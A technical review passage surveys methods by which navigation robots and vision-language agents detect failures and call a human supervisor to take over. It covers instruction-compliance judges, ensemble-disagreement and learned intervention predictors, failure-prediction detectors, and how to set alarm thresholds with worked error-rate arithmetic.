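More reasoning did not reliably help. On a set of hard pictures, GPT-5.4 Pro answered only 60 percent of the time, and 95 percent of those answers were right. A robot that uses such a judge needs a rule for what to do when the judge doesn't answer.

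### Turning the instruction into rules

Sakano and colleagues, whose cost map appeared earlier, propose writing instructions as formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements over time. One of their rules tells a drone to leave the airspace above a sidewalk within five seconds of entering it:

$$G\,(\text{over sidewalk} \rightarrow F_{[0,5]}\ \text{not over sidewalk})$$

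$G$ means "at all times", and $F_{[0,5]}$ means "at some moment in the next five seconds". Software can test a rule written with these operators on a planned path before the robot moves, and keep testing it while the robot moves. The test gives a margin as well as a yes or no. With a speed limit of 5 km/h, a robot moving at 4 km/h has a margin of 1 km/h. A negative margin is a violation.

The operator's instruction to turn right and stop by the bench could become

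$$F_{[0,10]}\big(\text{on right branch} \wedge F_{[0,60]}(\text{near bench} \wedge \text{speed}=0)\big)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The formula puts the turn before the stop, so a robot that stops at a bench before the corner does not satisfy it. But it is slow to detect a wrong turn. If the robot goes straight on at the corner, it still has until the end of the ten seconds to get onto the right branch, and at 1.25 meters per second it can travel 12.5 meters in that time. A second rule, such as never entering the crosswalk, would catch the error as soon as the predicted trajectory reached the crosswalk. Somebody has to work out that rule, because the operator did not mention a crosswalk.

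Sakano and colleagues translate their rules into formulas by hand and assume the translations are correct. They describe a design but report no experiments, so there are no error rates or times to compare with the other methods. The formulas take little computing, but the software must detect whether the robot is on a sidewalk or near a bench, so it is subject to the same labeling errors as the collision test.

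### From choosing an action to calling a human

The question, score and drawing methods were built to choose the best of several actions. If all five movements proposed to the robot arm are bad, it still makes one of them. Success rates therefore reveal little about how these methods would work as takeover triggers. A researcher would need to:

- have the method give a verdict on a single path, including cases where every available path is wrong
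- compare the verdicts with people's judgments of whether a takeover was needed, and count the misses and false alarms
- measure how far the robot travels between its first wrong move and the alert, including the time for processing images

One useful check is to compare a model's confidence at critical moments in successful and failed runs, as *Seek Before You Move* (2026) does. If the confidence is similar in both, it cannot be used to detect that the robot is lost.

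*MOON* (2026) counts an agent as off its route once it is more than 2 meters away, a threshold that can catch mistakes late and penalize reasonable driving. At the 30-degree fork from the previous section, a robot that wrongly goes straight would not be counted as off its route until it had driven more than 4 meters past the fork. A robot that takes a sensible detour around a parked van could also be counted as off its route.

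For this reason, *AVERT-VLN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids using distance alone. It is the only system here designed to call a human. Its Monitor, a small VLM, receives the instruction, the current image and up to eight earlier ones, then writes a short assessment ending in PASS or LOST. The Monitor was trained on 40,000 normal routes and 20,000 simulated ones in which the software deliberately sent the agent to a wrong target or kept it searching when the right one was in view. The agent keeps moving while the Monitor works. After a LOST verdict, the agent stops, and a human clicks on a point in the image or gives a turning command.

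Liu and colleagues tested the Monitor on 2,190 moments from recorded routes. The robot was lost in half of them. The Monitor detected 63.4 percent of these, and 56.1 percent of its alarms were correct. These figures imply about 694 correct alarms and 543 false ones, which means it raised an alarm at about half of the moments when the robot was not lost. All 17 other VLMs tested scored lower on a measure that combines the detection rate with the percentage of alarms that were correct.

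Even so, human help after the Monitor's alarms raised the R2R success rates of three navigation systems by 6.8 to 14.5 percentage points. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from asking at the right time, because Liu and colleagues do not report how often the human had to help, and frequent enough corrections will improve a route even if the requests are random. A comparison with random requests at the same rate would show what the Monitor contributes. One of the three systems rose from 55.4 to 69.9 percent success, but its score with a penalty for detours fell from 52.1 to 28.7.

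A navigation model's internal signals may also show that it is off course. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* examines attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which inputs affect each other. In successful runs, a few of these heads link successive images to successive parts of the instruction. When the agent goes off course, these links become more diffuse. A test based on three heads detected 44.6 percent of deviations, with a false-positive rate of 11.7 percent. The test needs almost no extra computing, but the navigation model runs only about once every three seconds. A sidewalk robot can drive 4 meters in that time.

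### Typical errors in judging instructions

**Left and right.** The predicted waypoints show which way the robot will turn, so a VLM is needed only to work out what the instruction requires. That can be hard if, for example, "the door on the left" means on the left after the next turn. Petrova and colleagues found that models followed lines running left to right, like English text, more accurately than lines running right to left, so a VLM asked to check the turn itself could do better on right turns than left ones.

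Software can also check "go forward five meters" by adding up the distances between waypoints. "Stop just before the door" is harder to check because the software needs the distance to the door. Even for the simple instruction to walk from a bookshelf to a lamp, all three VLMs in the *Sleep Walk* test drew paths that ran through or too close to one of the two objects.

A robot can also lose its place in the instruction. *Verify then Steer* (Hou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 failed runs of one vision-and-language navigation agent, measuring which part of the instruction most influenced each move. When the last part had the most influence, successful runs had covered about 80 percent of the distance to the goal on average, but failed runs had covered only 18 percent. In one run, the agent took a wrong turn at an ambiguous "tan couch", treated the rooms it then passed as the ones in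 the instruction, and stopped indoors to carry out "wait outside the house".

To find the cause, Hou and colleagues replaced some of the images from the wrong route with plain gray ones. In over 91 percent of these tests, the agent's focus moved back to an earlier part of the instruction, so the agent had been treating the wrong surroundings as progress. Their detector runs only when the agent proposes to stop, and by then a robot on a street could be several blocks away.

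A trigger could instead keep a list of the completed steps and compare the next one with the camera image. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) describes an agent that does this. The experimenters forced it to make a wrong move while its next step was to walk straight along a cabinet. No cabinet was in view, so the agent went back and found the right way.

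**Landmarks out of view.** The same rule can cause false alarms on a street. If a van hides the bench, or the bench is around the corner, the robot may not see it even on the correct route. A missing landmark should count against the path only when the robot has a clear view of where the landmark should be. Earlier images help with landmarks the robot has already passed, but the Monitor's eight images may not go back far enough on a long route.

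**Ambiguous instructions.** In the bookshelf test, the room had more than one lamp, and two of the models chose different ones. A judge that picks one lamp will flag a path to the other as non-compliant. A better judge would list the reasonable readings of the instruction and raise an alarm only if the path fits none of them. If the readings lead to different streets, the robot needs an answer from the operator before the routes split.

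### When the robot is right not to obey

Suppose the operator types "go straight", and after 20 meters a construction fence blocks the sidewalk. A judge that checks only compliance would approve a policy that keeps going straight and hits the fence, and would flag one that stops, even though it has a good reason to stop.

An instruction can also become unsafe after the operator gives it. An operator who types "cross now" sees slightly delayed video, and a car may have turned into the street in the meantime. If so, the robot should wait at the curb, even though this looks the same as a needless stop.

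A good trigger therefore has to judge whether the robot can safely carry out the instruction as well as whether the path follows it:

| | Path follows the instruction | Path departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot can safely obey | Keep driving | Try again or ask for a new instruction |
| Robot cannot safely obey | Stop before the hazard | Accept a safe stop or detour and give the operator the reason |

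The earlier paper, *Learning Language-Conditioned Traversability Representations for Adaptive Visual Navigation*, includes a model that makes the first of these judgments. It predicts whether the instructed route is feasible for the particular robot and draws a path only if it is. A flight of steps could then be feasible for a legged robot but not for a wheeled one. The prediction can be wrong, and a robot that misclassifies an open sidewalk as closed will stop unnecessarily. The robot should therefore send the operator the image and its reason for stopping, so that the operator can spot the mistake.

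The lower right cell of the table needs a limit because a detour may also be risky. For example, the only way around the fence may be through the road. A robot could go around a puddle without asking, but it should get approval before leaving the sidewalk. Sakano and colleagues similarly distinguish hard rules, which the robot must never break, from preferences, which only count against some routes. An operator's "go straight" could then override a preference but not a hard rule.

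### Asking a question instead of handing over control

At the fence, the robot can stop, send the operator a picture and ask whether to cross the street or turn back. The operator can answer with one click and leave the driving to the policy.

The robot needs a way to decide when to ask about an instruction. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a method for software agents that carry out text requests. Before each action, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and it must ask for clarification if the rating reaches a threshold. The agent is prompted to consider whether the user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has a particular one in mind. For example, either of two benches will do if an operator only wants the robot to wait out of the way, but if a customer is sitting on one of them, the robot should ask.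 The rating is the model's own estimate, so the threshold would have to be checked against real instructions.

VLN researchers have also trained agents to ask for help. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier system, *Just Ask*, whose agent asks either when it has low confidence in its next action or when it selects "ask" as an action, which it learns to do by trial and error. The second method can in principle account for the drawbacks of asking.

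The robot should ask the operator for help when an instruction is unclear or impossible to follow, provided that it can wait safely for the answer. If it is halfway across a road when it discovers that the opposite sidewalk is closed, it should first get out of traffic, and the operator may have to steer it with the joystick.

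## Triggers learned from uncertainty and past interventions

The tests so far each check for a specific problem, such as an obstacle on the path or a turn the operator did not ask for. Researchers have also built triggers that predict when a policy is likely to need help without explicitly representing collisions or instructions. These triggers are learned from data, such as the policy's own uncertainty or a record of when humans stepped in.

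### Handing over control during training

Learned triggers come from research on training policies. A policy trained only on recordings of good driving does badly once it drifts off course. DAgger, a standard remedy, lets the partly trained policy drive while a human gives the right command for every situation it gets into. At each step, the vehicle carries out either the human's command or the policy's, chosen at random with weighted odds.

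In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people steer badly under this arrangement because the vehicle repeatedly fails to follow their commands and the steering seems to lag. In their human-gated version, the human watches the policy drive, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and keeps full control until handing it back. The policy then trains on the human's commands from these takeovers. In a simulation of a two-lane road with parked cars about 30 meters apart, the policy learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method does not suit tasks in which people cannot quickly spot and correct a danger.

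They also collected data for a trigger that the robot could run itself. Their policy was an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained for the same task, and they measured its "doubt" by how much the networks' outputs differed. They logged the doubt at every takeover and averaged the last quarter of the log, recorded when the policy was closest to its final form. They used this average only to analyze the finished policy, but suggested that a later system could switch to a more cautious controller when the doubt exceeds this average. This threshold would be rather high. If the logged values are spread evenly around their average, half of those takeovers happened at a lower doubt, and the trigger would have missed them.

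The measure of doubt came from *EnsembleDAgger* by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), published a few months earlier. If $K$ networks propose the actions $a_1$ to $a_K$, with the average $\bar a$, their variance is

$$\text{Var}(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar a)^2$$

During training, the policy may act only if this variance is below one threshold and $\bar a$ is close enough to the human expert's action. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which builds on the method, uses the same two conditions but replaces the variance with the standard deviation. The second condition requires the human's command at every moment, so a robot driving without a human can use only the first. It then requests a takeover when $\text{Var}(a) > \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold.

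*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) adds an estimate of risk to this test for unfamiliar situations and limits human interventions to a rate that the designer must choose in advance.

### Why disagreement is not danger

Menda and colleagues reason that expert drivers keep away from danger, so a situation unlike those in the experts' recordings is probably closer to danger. In a test with a simulated pendulum, the variance across ten networks was low near the training data and higher elsewhere, so it measures how familiar a situation is. Menda and colleagues only assume that unfamiliar situations are dangerous, and that assumption will often be wrong on a sidewalk.

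Suppose each of five networks outputs a steering angle as the robot approaches a glass door. The angles are 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0 degrees, so their variance is only 0.4, but all five lead into the glass. The angles agree because the networks learned from the same recordings, which contained either no glass doors or only open ones.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the middle of a wide sidewalk. Three networks steer 20 degrees left and two steer 20 degrees right, so the variance is 384 even though every proposal is safe. The alarm is false if the robot follows one of the networks, but if it follows their average, 4 degrees to the left, it hits the pedestrian, and the alarm is correct only because averaging created the danger. Menda and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the expert mostly has a single preferred action, which is not true of going around a pedestrian.

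In the driving-simulator runs of Cai and colleagues, discussed in the first section, the trigger that missed a turning car and fired on an easy curve used this variance rule. The false alarm on the curve suggests a problem with any fixed threshold during training, since the trigger can keep firing in places the policy has mastered.

### AIM: learning when the human would step in

Cai and colleagues instead propose AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism), which predicts human interventions directly. It trains a function $Q(s, a)$ that scores action $a$ in situation $s$. A higher score means a human would be more likely to step in.

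The training starts from situations in which the human drove. The human's own action $a_h$ gets a target score of −1. The software also computes the action $a_r$ that the current policy would take in the same situation, and gives it a target of +1 if

$$\lVert a_r - a_h\rVert^2 > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the human's. In the driving simulator, an action consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.04 and the human brakes hard, with the action (0, −0.8). A policy that would accelerate, with (0, 0.3), differs by 1.21, so its action gets a target of +1. A policy that would brake almost as hard, with (0, −0.7), differs by only 0.01 and gets no such target. As the policy improves, fewer of its actions get +1 and the scores fall.

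These targets exist only where the human has driven. AIM extends them to other situations by temporal-difference learning, which pulls each score toward a reduced version of the score one step later:

$$Q(s,a) \approx \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 (an assumed value), a score of 1 at a mistake becomes 0.9 one step earlier and 0.59 five steps earlier. The trigger can therefore fire before the policy makes the mistake, whereas the variance describes only the current step. The maximum uses the highest-scoring next action, which is the worst one available, so the estimate tends to be cautious.

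The robot requests human help when the score $Q(s, a_r)$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$. The threshold is the 95th percentile of scores in situations the robot encountered while driving itself, and the software recalculates it after each takeover. The robot resumes control when its proposed action is close enough to the human's.

Setting $\beta$ at a percentile controls how often the robot asks for help but doesn't limit how much danger it accepts. By definition, about 5 percent of the recorded situations score above $\beta$, whether the policy is good or bad. This is useful in training, where the aim is to spend the human's time on the worst situations. But a working robot that checks five times per second would average one positive check every four seconds, so a delivery company would need a different way to set the threshold.

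In the driving simulator, each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's time. The table shows how often the trained policies then reached their destination without help.

| Method | Who starts the takeover | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Human | 61% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Robot | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 58% |
| AIM | Robot | 82% |
| AIM without temporal-difference learning | Robot | 57% |
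| The expert itself | – | 84% |

Cai and colleagues report that AIM improved on ThriftyDAgger by 40 percent in takeover cost and learning efficiency. The improvement seems to come partly from where AIM triggers requests for help. On a straight test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, it triggered them only near the obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger triggered them along the whole row of obstacles. Without temporal-difference learning, AIM did no better than the older methods.

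The "human" in these experiments was another neural network. During the first two runs, it stepped in whenever the policy's action differed from its own by more than $\epsilon$, the same rule AIM uses to assign its targets. A real supervisor does not follow this rule. Someone who would have passed a pedestrian on the left will usually let the robot pass on the right, but AIM would label the robot's choice +1. The results therefore support using AIM to train policies in simulation, but provide little evidence about how well it would call a supervisor to a robot on the street.

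In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion and Karaman (2023) trained a small network to request help from a real person for a navigation policy in simulated buildings. They trained it on only eight routes on which the person had interrupted the policy. On ten test routes, the policy reached its goal on seven alone and on all ten with help. The person controlled 37 percent of the path, so the policy might have improved nearly as much if the help had come at arbitrary times.

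A second version learned by trial and error, with a route planner in place of the human and a penalty for frequent requests. It also succeeded on all ten routes, with the human controlling only 21 percent of the path. It tended to ask for help near the start of a route and less often later. On a sidewalk, this habit could result in the robot not asking for help at a difficult crossing near the end.

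### Late and inconsistent labels

Intervention records show when a human acted, which is after the problem began. *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) includes a series of images from a driving simulator in which the car has left its lane by the first image, but the expert does not steer until the fourth. A trigger trained on such records may fire just as late, and the supervisor then needs time to respond to the alert. If the trigger fires one second late and the supervisor takes two seconds to respond, a robot moving at 1.25 meters per second travels 3.75 meters between the start of the problem and the response.

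Bi and colleagues correct the training data by backtracking, which changes the recorded commands for the last few steps before a takeover. Suppose the policy was driving straight four steps earlier, and the human's first command is to steer 0.8 to the left. A linear blend would change the commands for the three intermediate steps to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. They also train the policy to predict where the car should be five steps, or 1.25 seconds, ahead. By then the human has usually brought the car back on course, so a late reaction affects the target less. In the simulator, the two corrections together gave the longest drives between interventions. Bi and colleagues also used backtracking to train a small real truck to drive among pedestrians.

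These corrections improve the policy's driving, but a trigger depends more on which situations are labeled as bad. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) labels the last 15 steps before a takeover, about 3 meters of driving, as bad and everything before that as good enough. It then uses these labels to train a score with a threshold between good and bad.

In a test on a one-tenth-scale car, the method learned to take a right turn without collisions from 311 steps of human driving. HG-DAgger needed only 223 steps, but its final policy steered much more jerkily because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries and not from the calm driving during which the human did not intervene.

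The fixed 3-meter window can label too much or too little driving as bad. If a child runs in front of the robot half a second before the takeover, most of the 3 meters was good driving, and the trigger learns to raise false alarms on an ordinary sidewalk. If the robot took the wrong street a minute before the takeover, almost all of the bad driving is labeled good. The method also counts driving as good whenever the supervisor doesn't intervene, including when the supervisor is looking away from the screen.

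People also differ in when they step in. Using a simulated expert, Spencer and colleagues found that learning slowed when the expert was too eager, which prevented mistakes the policy could have learned from, or too passive, which gave it too little correction. In a racing game, an expert that judged similar situations inconsistently limited how well the policy could perform. The researchers asked the human in the model-car tests to step in as consistently as possible, and left differences between several experts to future work.

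A delivery company would have many supervisors, some of whom wait for a robot to get stuck before they act. If half the supervisors would take over at a certain gap and half would not, a score trained on targets of +1 and −1 settles near 0 there, which matches nobody's judgment. A small change in the threshold then determines whether the trigger fires. Recording which supervisor made each intervention would at least let the company separate differences between people from differences between situations.

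### Predicting failure from how earlier runs ended

Another approach uses only whether each run succeeded, not when a person intervened. *SAFE* (2025) applies it to vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. SAFE reads the last internal layer before the model produces its action.

In its simpler version, a small network converts the layer's values $e_\tau$ at each step $\tau$ into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the sum so far:

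$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Here $g$ is the small network and $\sigma$ maps its output to that range. Training raises the score in runs that failed and lowers it in runs that succeeded. Within a run, the score can never fall, so the alarm threshold has to rise with time. This works for a robot arm whose tasks take roughly the same time. Sidewalk trips have no standard length, so a sidewalk robot would need a score that can fall again after a difficult stretch. SAFE's second version uses a network with memory, and its score can fall.

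The tests measured the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, on simulated tasks that the detector had not seen in training. SAFE averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative and 0.71 for the variance among ten sampled actions. For one model, OpenVLA, the model's probabilities for its own outputs scored between 0.50 and 0.54, hardly better than chance, while SAFE scored 0.73. Sampling ten actions also made one model take about 1.5 times as long and another more than twice as long, while SAFE added less than a millisecond.

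These scores use the highest value in the whole run, so an alarm after the mistake still counts. In the examples from a real robot arm, SAFE raised the alarm after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. An arm can often pick the object up again, but an alarm that comes after a robot has hit a pedestrian is too late to prevent harm.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, try to raise the alarm earlier by predicting what the proposed action will lead to. Their system has two parts:

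- The detector estimates the risk from the current camera images. It learns from successful and failed runs, and doesn't need access to the policy's internal layers.
- The predictor takes the detector's summary of the scene and the policy's next movements, usually ten steps, and estimates what the summary will be after those movements. The detector's final layer then scores this predicted scene.

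The system raises an alarm if either part exceeds its threshold. This comes closest to what a trigger on a predicted trajectory needs, since the robot can reject a movement before making it. To check that the predictor uses the movements, Liu and colleagues replaced them with movements from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs it catches and the share of successful runs it does not flag.

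Across four simulated settings, the whole system averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The first alarm came on average 40 percent of the way through a failed run, counting every missed failure as 100 percent. Diff-DAgger, a method based on a policy's uncertainty, raised its alarms much earlier in one setting, at 16 percent, but its balanced accuracy there was 0.53, close to chance. On a real arm that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, the new system again reached 0.80. The detector takes about 10 milliseconds, and the predictor adds about 14 to the policy's running time, so both would fit between AURA's checks. The experimenters recorded the alarms without stopping the robot, so the tests do not show how many failures a stop would have prevented.

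The risk labels would need changing for a sidewalk robot. Liu and colleagues assign a risk of 0 to every moment of a successful run, and a risk that rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a failed run. In a 20-minute delivery that ends in a collision, the ten-minute mark would get a risk of 0.5, even if the robot was driving perfectly at that point. A designer could cut the trip into short pieces, but would then have to decide where the failure began.

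Both methods also need failures to learn from. For its tests on a real arm, *SAFE* used 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, or 390 in total. An arm that drops a cup does little harm, but collecting that many real collisions on a public street would be unsafe. Simulated collisions are the obvious substitute, provided that a detector trained on them still works on real images.

### InFeR: detecting unfamiliar scenes in visual navigation

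Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, need neither failures nor interventions, and they work on camera-based navigation itself. They retrain a navigation policy on its original recordings of successful driving, with one change to the training objective. Between the camera image and the steering command, the network has to compress the image into a set of bell curves with means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$. Training rewards the policy for copying the human's driving and penalizes curves that differ from a standard one, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The size of the difference is

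$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln \sigma_i^2\right)$$

For a familiar scene, the means stay near 0, the standard deviations stay near 1, and the score is low. A single mean of 3 adds 4.5 to the score. An unfamiliar image tends to produce curves far from the standard ones, so the robot treats a high score as a sign of likely failure. Wang and colleagues set the threshold using recordings of normal driving held out of training.

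The compression should also reduce false alarms from harmless novelty, because the network keeps mainly the information useful for steering. In one example, the alarm was attributed to a closed door when the network had learned to steer, but to the texture of the floor when it had learned only to reconstruct images.

After an alarm, the software computes a heatmap of the image regions that raised the score and divides it into left, center and right. The robot turns away from a problem on one side or retraces its last movements if the problem is in the center. If the score stays high after a set number of attempts, the robot stops and calls a human.

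The researchers tested this on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, with 20 trials for each type of failure. The table gives the results for a path-following policy. The last column is for a version that chose recovery movements at random instead of using the heatmap.

| Failure | Right response | Detected | Handled correctly | Handled without heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images go black | Call a human | 100% | 100% | 100% |
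| Dead end | Call a human | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| Obstacle with a way around it | Recover alone | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Person or object suddenly close | Recover alone | 90% | 85% | 55% |

A second policy, which steers toward a goal image, detected an unreachable goal in all 20 trials and correctly called for help in 19. The path-following policy also completed a 300-meter route through a cluttered indoor plaza and a park, and recovered from three failures without human help.

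These are the most relevant results for a sidewalk robot, but every trial in the table included a failure, so the detection rates do not show how often the robot would raise an alarm on an ordinary trip. In one recording, chairs and tables set off the alarm too early. The robot took about 5 seconds to determine that it needed a human when the images went black, and 11 seconds at a dead end. These delays are acceptable in a corridor, but a robot whose camera fails halfway across a road should not spend 5 seconds trying to recover.

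### What a learned trigger adds to the explicit tests

| Method | What the trigger uses | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | Disagreement between networks | Simulated pendulum and running robot |
| HG-DAgger | A human's judgment, with doubt logged | Simulation, and a real car with simulated obstacles |
| AIM | Predicted human intervention | Simulated driving and a grid world |
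| SAFE | The policy's internal layers | Simulated and real robot arms |
| ReAP | Camera images and the proposed action | Simulated and real robot arms |
| InFeR | Unfamiliarity inside the policy | Real four-legged robot |

The main benefit of learned triggers is that nobody has to list the hazards in advance. If the camera image goes black, AURA's pixel test may find no obstacles and approve the path, while InFeR detected this camera failure every time. A flooded underpass or a garden hose across the sidewalk could also raise the score, even if the segmentation model has no category for it.

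A learned trigger can catch a hazard only if the hazard looks unusual to the policy. A robot may raise no alarm when it confidently takes the wrong fork on an ordinary street or approaches a familiar-looking curb at a bad angle. Conversely, the first snow of the winter could set off alarms on every street at once, when supervisors are least able to handle them. A learned trigger therefore cannot replace a collision test or a comparison with the instruction.

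A learned trigger also gives the supervisor no readable reason for its alert. An alert from a collision test can include the words "wall, 2 meters ahead", but a supervisor who sees only a score of 0.83 cannot tell whether to brake, give a new instruction or clean the lens. InFeR's heatmap narrows the search by marking part of the image, but the supervisor still has to work out what is wrong there. If an explicit test fires at the same time, the robot should show that test's reason first. If only the learned trigger fires, the robot should slow down or stop in a safe place to give the supervisor time to find the problem in the video.

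## Setting the threshold: false alarms, misses and repeated checks

Most triggers compute a score and fire when it passes a threshold, such as AURA's 10 percent limit on overlap with obstacles. A lower threshold catches more of the moments that need a takeover but causes more false alarms.

The choice of threshold can greatly affect how many problems are caught. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) studied a four-legged robot that reads gauges. A model predicts the next camera frame, and a large prediction error suggests that something is wrong with the view. They set thresholds using the scores of 45 normal videos and tested them on 53 videos with problems such as glare, shadows or blur. A threshold at the 90th percentile of the normal scores caught 50 of the 53, and one at the 95th percentile caught 46.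 A threshold at the highest normal score caught none, because at least one normal video scored as high as or higher than every problem video.

### When takeovers are rare

If few frames need a takeover, most alarms can be false even when the test is accurate. Suppose one frame in 1,000 needs a takeover, and the test catches 95 percent of these frames and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. In 100,000 frames, it flags 95 correctly and 1,998 wrongly, so only about 4.5 percent of its alarms are real. Catching all 100 frames that need a takeover would raise this to 4.8 percent. For half the alarms to be real, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.1 percent of the frames that don't need a takeover.

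False alarms add up when checks are frequent. At five checks per second, a robot makes 18,000 checks an hour, and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent flags 180 of them. Those could be 180 separate alerts or a single 36-second alert caused by a puddle. Alerts per hour or per trip therefore measure the supervisor's workload better than a false-alarm rate per check.

This effect is hard to see in tests that contain many failures. In a test where the robot was lost half the time, 56.1 percent of the alarms from AVERT-VLN's Monitor were correct. If the robot were lost 1 percent of the time and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 1.3 percent of the alarms would be correct.

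### What each error costs

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example of 100,000 frames, suppose a stricter threshold catches 80 percent of the frames that need a takeover and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of the rest. It misses 15 more frames than the looser threshold but raises about 1,800 fewer false alarms. The looser threshold is better only if one miss is worse than about 120 false alarms. That is plausible when the robot could hit a pedestrian, but not when a wrong turn delays the robot by a minute. The collision and compliance triggers therefore need separate thresholds.

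If the score is the actual probability $p$ that a takeover is needed, the rule is simple. With a cost $C_M$ for a miss and $C_F$ for a false alarm, the trigger should fire when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss is 120 times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger should fire when the probability reaches 0.8 percent. But few scores are real probabilities. A 10 percent overlap, for example, does not mean a 10 percent chance of a collision. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, warn that the probability a navigation policy gives its chosen action does not reliably estimate whether that action is right. With such scores, a designer has to count the misses and false alarms at several thresholds on labeled recordings, then compare the totals, weighting each miss by how much worse it is than a false alarm.

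It helps to write down how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. Ho and colleagues say in one place that avoiding false positives is more critical for safe deployment, and in another that false positives are preferable to false negatives in safety-critical work.

### Waiting for several frames

A common way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only after three flagged frames in a row. If each harmless frame had an independent 1 percent chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. At 18,000 checks an hour, that would mean one false alarm about every 56 hours.

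Real errors are not independent, because the same puddle causes a false flag in every frame until the robot has passed it. Suppose 160 of the 180 falsely flagged frames in an hour come from eight puddles, each causing 20 consecutive flags, and the other 20 are isolated. The rule removes the isolated flags but still leaves eight alarms an hour.

Waiting for the third frame also delays the alarm by 0.4 seconds after the first. In that time, a robot travels 0.6 meters at 1.5 meters per second and 2.3 meters at 5.8 meters per second. If the test misses a frame, the count restarts and the delay grows. In the earlier example of a 10-centimeter curb, the image test had only about three frames in which to flag the curb, so missing one would mean no alarm.

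Requiring the test to flag three of the last five frames allows for gaps in detection. If the test flags a real obstacle in 80 percent of frames, independently each time, this rule fires within five frames 94 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a rule requiring three in a row. If errors are independent, it also raises about ten times as many false alarms as the three-in-a-row rule.

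Another option is to add up recent scores. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) compared this with using only the current score and with adding up all scores since the start of the run, on robot manipulation tasks. Using only the current score flagged most successful runs as failures and gave warnings only slightly earlier than a short window of recent scores did. Adding up all scores gave much later warnings, and it recognized failed runs mainly because they lasted longer and so reached higher totals.

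How long a robot waits before responding to a predicted failure can depend on the response. Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, tested a robot that steers a guidewire through models of the brain's veins. It shows a warning as soon as the predicted risk of failure reaches 50 percent. It pulls the wire back only if the risk stays above 80 percent for six steps in a row, since pulling back can prolong the procedure or rub the wire against the vessel wall. On a sidewalk, a short stop usually does little harm, so it may be better for the robot to instead brake at the first flag within its stopping distance but wait for three flags before calling the supervisor.

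### Combining two triggers

With two triggers, the robot can call for help if either one fires or only if both do. Suppose the first catches 90 percent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, and the second catches 80 percent with a rate of 1 percent. If their errors are independent, the combinations perform as follows:

| Rule | Failures caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either fires | 98% | 3.0% |
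| Both fire | 72% | 0.02% |

Requiring both triggers to fire before a human takes over reduces false alarms, while accepting either one reduces misses. Both rules are less effective when the triggers use the same camera image, because the triggers then share many of their errors. Requiring both does not remove a false alarm if a reflection sets off both triggers, and accepting either does not prevent a miss if neither detects a glass door.

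Römer's team tested both rules with real scores. One score measured how unfamiliar the camera images were, and the other how uncertain the policy was about its next actions. With a threshold that varied over the run, requiring both scores to raise an alarm caught 72 percent of failed runs and left 84 percent of successful runs without a false alarm. Accepting either score caught 98 percent of failed runs but left only 18 percent of successful runs without a false alarm. The team prefers to require both, because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, but suggests accepting either if a failure could endanger people.

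For AURA, either trigger has to be enough to call the supervisor. If both were required, the robot would never call for help over a wrong turn that passes the collision test. The supervisor therefore receives the false alarms from both triggers.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from successful runs so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate $\alpha$. It works with any score and needs no examples of failure. The steps are:

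1. Record $n$ successful runs that the developers did not use to train the trigger.
2. Take the highest score from each run.
3. Sort these $n$ scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the $k$-th score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 29 runs and $\alpha$ = 0.05, $k$ is 30 × 0.95 = 28.5, rounded up to 29, so the threshold is the highest score seen. If a new successful run resembles the other 29, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 30. Its chance of having the highest score, and so of raising a false alarm, is 1 in 30, or 3.3 percent.

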